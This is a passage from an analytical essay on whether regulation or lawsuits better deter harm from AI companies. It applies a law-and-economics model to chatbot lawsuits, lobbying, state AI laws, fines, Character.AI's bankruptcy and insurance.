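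His reasons for easing the burden of proof resemble Glaeser and Shleifer's account of the subversion of justice more closely than anything in the other works. Plaintiffs need expert witnesses, but much of the expertise sits inside the AI companies. Many of the leading independent testers used to work there and may still own shares. Their organisations also depend on the companies for access to the models, and academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. These ties can help the defendant even without bribery. Injured workers around 1900 had similar trouble with their witnesses.

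Even so, Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs may overcome these difficulties, and he would change the rules of evidence to help them. He argues for regulation on other grounds. Society relies on the companies to find the dangers because they know most about the risks, but the prospect of being sued gives them a reason not to look for dangers or not to disclose them. Liability may even encourage recklessness, because a company that already owes more than it can pay might rush into something riskier in the hope of earning enough to pay. He concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" and that ex ante regulation is urgent, though in September 2024 he had written that prescriptive regulation might be premature.

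Ramakrishnan would probably agree with Glaeser and Shleifer that regulators are needed, but disagree about what they should do first. In "The Rise of the Regulatory State", inspectors check whether a firm has taken a known precaution. Ramakrishnan would have a regulator, or an independent expert with legal powers, first make sure that companies are investigating what could go wrong.

A more familiar argument for regulation is that it prevents harm, while lawsuits only compensate for it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) attributes a version of this argument to the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski. Glaeser and Shleifer would not accept this simple version, since liability also prevents harm if the firm expects to pay damages. Scherer himself wanted to keep lawsuits. According to Ramakrishnan, he proposed strict liability for AI systems that a dedicated agency had not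 certified as safe.

In *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023), Sarel applies economists' usual tests to the European Union's AI Act and two directives on liability, all still proposals at the time. He asks whether there is a market failure, then whether to use regulation, liability or both, and finally whether liability should be strict or based on negligence. He finds that sorting AI systems by risk does not guarantee that the rules will apply only where markets fail. Combining regulation with liability could close gaps, but it could also distort incentives. If breaking a regulation makes a company more likely to lose a lawsuit, the company may take excessive precautions to avoid being sued.

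Sarel concentrates on how the law affects precautions, levels of activity and the search for information. Such analysis mostly assumes that a court will enforce the rule, an assumption Glaeser and Shleifer drop. Dropping it strengthens the case for combining regulation with liability, because with both in place, neither penalty has to be large enough to be worth fighting. Sarel could reply that this works only if lawmakers set both at the right level, and that the European proposals gave them little guidance on how to do so.

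### The case for doing less

Other authors would add as little new law as possible. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, offers "a defense of doing less". It argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation that entrenches established companies and suppresses experiments. According to the article, better tools already exist in the common law, the general principles that judges develop case by case.

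This position needs courts that can hold a powerful defendant to account, so it conflicts directly with Glaeser and Shleifer's account of the nineteenth century. Its defenders would most likely reply that large companies would capture a new AI agency or help to write its rules, a danger that Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge. An AI company would also find it harder to rewrite the law of negligence for the whole economy than to shape a statute about AI, because many other groups would object. But plaintiffs who can't afford to enforce a good general rule would still get little benefit from it.

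The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a related case against special liability for AI. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025) warns that heavier penalties for using AI would deter adoption and favour well-resourced organisations over start-ups and nonprofits. Glaeser and Shleifer's model partly supports this, since small firms would bear the full heavier penalty and the largest would not. But their remedy would be a smaller and more certain penalty, whereas AEI would rely on the general law.

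Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has written with Ramakrishnan on AI regulation, distrusts liability because he thinks it overreached in the twentieth century, with courts becoming too hard on large firms. Glaeser and Shleifer take a similar view of the late twentieth century. If Ball is right about today's courts, companies may want regulation to protect them from juries, and the public has less need of it as a substitute for lawsuits. Ball proposes a system of private governance but does not oppose all public rules. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes from their joint work, he and Ball write that the main task of regulation, at least for now, is arguably to help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

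Hadfield and Clark describe one form of private governance in detail. The government would set the results it wants, such as high confidence that a model cannot help terrorists make biological weapons. AI companies would have to hire a licensed private regulator, which would develop tests and impose requirements. The government would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and could revoke the licence of any regulator that failed.

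Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate, but he and Hadfield openly acknowledge the danger of capture. A private regulator has to sell its services to the companies it oversees, so it may help them to cheat. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak federal oversight that preceded the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, a company might not need to spend anything on subverting a strict regulator if it could hire a more lenient one. Hadfield and Clark answer that rival regulators would have reason to expose each other's cheating, and that the government could withdraw licences. They accept that this would work only if the government pays for proper oversight and is willing to act.

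## Do the model's conditions hold for AI companies?

Glaeser and Shleifer wrote about railroads and trusts, so applying their conditions to AI companies goes beyond their paper. The worked examples use invented figures to illustrate each condition. When the harm is common and visible, as in the lawsuits over chatbots, evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that courts handle AI companies better than they handled the railroads. They would probably do much worse with a rare catastrophe.

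### Can the people who sue afford to?

In the model, large firms subvert the courts because the penalty needed to deter them grows with their scale, while X, the cost of subversion, stays the same. Some AI developers are certainly large. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, and the people suing it include bereaved parents and users who say its chatbot drove them into psychosis.

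These plaintiffs have more help than a brakeman's widow had. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation and advocacy group, announced three suits against OpenAI, sharing the work with a specialist law centre and a large trial firm. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the group had already brought a dozen others. A San Francisco court is handling many of those together. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in the same week as the announcement, and Florida had sued in June.

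The states' involvement matters because Glaeser and Shleifer thought defendants were much less likely to subvert a court when a powerful public body brought the case. They had regulators in mind, but an attorney general can also wait out a long case, and OpenAI would have to defeat the states in nine separate courts.

The model also assumes that the cost of a precaution grows with the firm. A railroad with more trains has to fit more brakes, but retraining a chatbot to respond better to talk of suicide costs roughly the same for one million users as for a hundred million. Suppose a precaution costs 100 whatever the firm's size, and a firm that skips it has a 10% chance of an accident. Negligence damages just above 1,000 then deter a firm of any size, so growth alone does not make firms harder for courts to deter.

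Other precautions do cost more as a company grows. When the chatbot company Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its bots, the amount of business it gave up depended on how many young users it had.

### How have the lawsuits ended?

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families followed. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. According to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reposted CNN report, the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026. After the suits, the company added links to mental health resources and restricted users under 18.

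So a parent got past the company's first legal defences and reached a settlement in less than two years, and the company became more careful. The lawsuits may not be the only reason it did, since senators were also investigating its safety practices. The parties kept the settlement terms private, so outsiders can't tell whether the families received anything close to their full loss. They therefore lack the kind of evidence that was most informative about the courts around 1900, the size of payments.

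The October suits against OpenAI are at an early stage. The states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. These cases will be a harder test of the courts because OpenAI can afford to litigate for much longer than Character.AI could.

Glaeser and Shleifer's definition of subverting justice includes delay and superior lawyers, so it could cover almost any expensive defence. But OpenAI is entitled to defend itself, and a company that disputes whether its chatbot caused a death, or asks a judge to dismiss a weak claim, is not subverting justice in any ordinary sense. A narrower test would be whether a company escapes damages that it would have owed if both sides had equal resources. That would be hard to show for any AI company so far, and the outcomes of these cases can be explained without suspecting bribery.

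*Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) classified 559 federal court opinions involving AI, issued between 2006 and April 2026. Only 38 were mainly about harmful conduct such as negligence, and one of those was about a company that allegedly hadn't paid for an AI service. Another 135 were about intellectual property. The largest group, 217, were about the use of AI in litigation, typically a party submitting documents that a chatbot had written.

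Excluding those 217, corporations were defendants in 77% of the opinions, and individuals were plaintiffs in 44%. So individuals do get to court, but more often over consumer protection or privacy than over injuries.

The small number of injury cases is weak evidence that the courts are failing. A case that settles early may never produce an opinion, and the dataset leaves out state courts, where most of the chatbot suits against OpenAI are. Yu and colleagues also compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents and found that the courts deal with only part of the harm, largely because existing law recognises only some kinds of harm. That may be a good reason to regulate, but it is closer to Shavell's point about harms that never lead to a suit than to Glaeser and Shleifer's point about defendants who subvert the courts.

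### Influence over the rules

In the model, firms can escape a penalty but can't change the law. AI companies and their investors are trying to influence the law. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund later opposed the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on advanced AI.

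But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. All this spending is lawful, and a company may sincerely think a rule is bad.

Much of the fight has been over pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which shows that the industry does not always get what it wants from Congress. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

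Congress could still weaken regulation and liability together. Tort law is mostly state law, so one broad federal statute could override both a state's safety rules and its residents' right to sue. A company that would otherwise have to pay X in nine state courts could then get a similar result from Congress alone.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of the worry that industry also dominates the information regulators receive. They examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical studies.

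It is weak evidence about capture more generally. Companies can also influence officials in private meetings or through the prospect of future jobs, and the number of citations in a comment is a poor measure of its effect. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. In another study they cite, of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

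### Can an inspector find the missing precaution?

Regulation needs smaller penalties than liability only if an inspector is more likely to find a missing precaution than a careless firm is to have an accident. This condition is easy to meet when the accident is a rare catastrophe. If a careless developer has a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, even an inspector who finds only one missing precaution in a hundred meets it.

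The harder requirement is knowing which precautions work. Weil is right that experts don't know how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, but a precaution can be worth requiring even if it probably won't help. Suppose one costs $50 million and, if it works, halves a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Success would save $1 billion on average, so the precaution is worth its cost if it has more than a 5% chance of working.

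This argument is much weaker for costly precautions, such as delaying a model for a year, and for precautions that might backfire by making a company overconfident. It also depends on the 0.2%, which nobody knows how to measure.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem by requiring companies to report what they do. The main laws on the most advanced models differ in how quickly a developer must report a serious incident and in what it risks by breaking the rules:

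| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

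SB 53 also makes large developers publish a safety framework and protects whistleblowers. These are the kind of rules Glaeser and Shleifer favour, because an official can easily see whether a framework exists, and employees can report violations. Checking whether the company follows its framework is harder. California requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require an independent audit.

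The American fines look too small. If an inspector catches a violation half the time, a fine of $1 million deters a company only from skipping precautions that cost less than $500,000. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, which on the same assumption would deter it from skipping precautions that cost up to $300 million. Regulation fails in the model when firms would rather fight fines than pay them, but companies in the two American states may find it cheaper to pay the fines than to take the precautions.

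Lawsuits can also discourage companies from complying with reporting duties. The states' complaints against OpenAI cite the company's own admissions about a recent incident. If a disclosure could add $100 million to a company's losses in court, a $1 million fine for staying silent may not be enough to make it disclose. This supports Ramakrishnan's worry that liability gives companies a reason not to look for dangers. It also means the fine for hiding an incident has to take account of what the company might lose by reporting it.

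Outside auditors could help regulators find missing precautions. Reuters reported in early December that six companies are to hire them by December 31 under the White House accord of September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline faces no fine. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may have no common standard to apply. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, which creates the risk that Hadfield and Clark identified in credit-rating agencies.

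### Penalties too large to collect

The $50 million precaution also shows why courts would struggle to deter a catastrophe. If an inspector would notice half the time that the precaution was missing, a fine just above $100 million would be enough to make the company take it. Negligence damages would have to exceed $25 billion, because the company would expect to pay them only 0.2% of the time. Under strict liability, damages would have to exceed $50 billion. Becker's rare, heavy penalties are hard to enforce for the same reason, but the numbers here are far more extreme.

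Weil's punitive damages for near misses would reduce the problem. If near misses happened ten times as often as catastrophes, the negligence damages for each would need to exceed only $2.5 billion, though that is still 25 times the fine. A company that could escape any penalty by spending $500 million would pay the fine but fight the damages.

A poorer company would not need to fight a penalty it couldn't pay. The largest effective penalty for a company is therefore X or the value of everything it owns, whichever is smaller. Glaeser and Shleifer's model includes only the first limit, and the second comes from Shavell's point about judgment-proof defendants.

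Character.AI is a small example of the second limit. It reached a $1 billion valuation within two years of its founding, but it had only $50 million to $100 million in assets when it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. The lawsuits were only part of the trouble. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed its high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

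*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that in early December a buyer won the chatbot platform with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other value, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain other assets. The sales still needed a judge's approval. Together the bids are worth little more than the lowest estimate of the company's debts, before deducting the costs of the bankruptcy.

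According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The buyer would then generally not have to pay for harm the platform had already caused, and injured people would share what was left of the proceeds with other creditors. The platform, its technology and many of its staff could therefore carry on elsewhere without the old liabilities. The founders had already returned to Google, and the previous chief executive had joined Disney.

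None of this requires bad faith, since bankruptcy law exists partly to keep useful businesses running. Families may recover more if they can also sue a richer company, as they did here by suing Google, which joined the settlements. But a $1 trillion catastrophe would cost more than almost any company, including Google, could pay.

### How much could insurance do?

Compulsory insurance would help most with a company like Character.AI. If it had been required to hold, say, $200 million of cover, injured users would have had a source of money outside the bankruptcy. An insurer might also have demanded restrictions on under-18s sooner.

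Some insurers are wary of covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can price cover for car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but they have far less experience with harm from AI. A legal requirement to buy cover could therefore act as a ban if no insurer would sell it. Lawmakers may think a ban is right for the most dangerous systems, but it would be hard on a small company with a harmless product.

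Insurance also doesn't remove the incentive to fight claims. The insurer pays the damages, so it has good reason to contest them, and it probably has more litigation experience than the company. For a catastrophe, the limit on the policy matters more. An insurer that has sold $1 billion of cover loses the same amount whether the harm is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so its premium reflects only a thousandth of the larger loss. The government could insure the rest, but it would then have to set a premium or safety rules itself, and so would face the regulator's problem of judging the risk.

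### What could shift the balance?

AI itself could make suing cheaper. A family's lawyers could use it to search a company's internal documents or draft motions, which would reduce the advantage of a defendant with a large legal team. Lower costs could also make smaller claims worth bringing, which would weaken Posner's argument about the fixed cost of a lawsuit.

The evidence so far is mixed. Most of the 217 opinions on AI in legal proceedings concern AI-generated documents that a judge had to scrutinise. In one, a plaintiff suing United Airlines had used AI improperly to answer a motion. These opinions probably overstate the problem, because a judge has little reason to mention AI that worked well. But companies will use the same tools, and cheap drafting could help them prolong a case. AI will help plaintiffs most when they lack money for legal work, and least when the company withholds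 the evidence.

Stronger disclosure laws could do more to help injured people get evidence. If a company must report incidents and keep records of its safety tests, an injured person's lawyer can request those reports and records. State attorneys general can also keep bringing cases that no family could afford.

Lawmakers could combine regulation and liability, as the 2003 version of the model allows, but the best mixture depends on the harm. Suppose again that a precaution against catastrophe costs $50 million, and that the company can escape any single penalty above $500 million. With a 0.2% chance of an accident, damages add at most $1 million to the expected cost of skipping the precaution. Fines have to add the other $49 million, so nearly all of the deterrence comes from regulation.

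Frequent harms are different because liability could provide much of the incentive to prevent them. Suppose that $50 million of safeguards would prevent ten deaths a year for which a court would hold the company responsible. Damages of just over $5 million per death would then make the safeguards worth buying. A company might still spend heavily to avoid a precedent that exposed it to every later claim, but a court could plausibly order awards of that size, and a large company could pay them.
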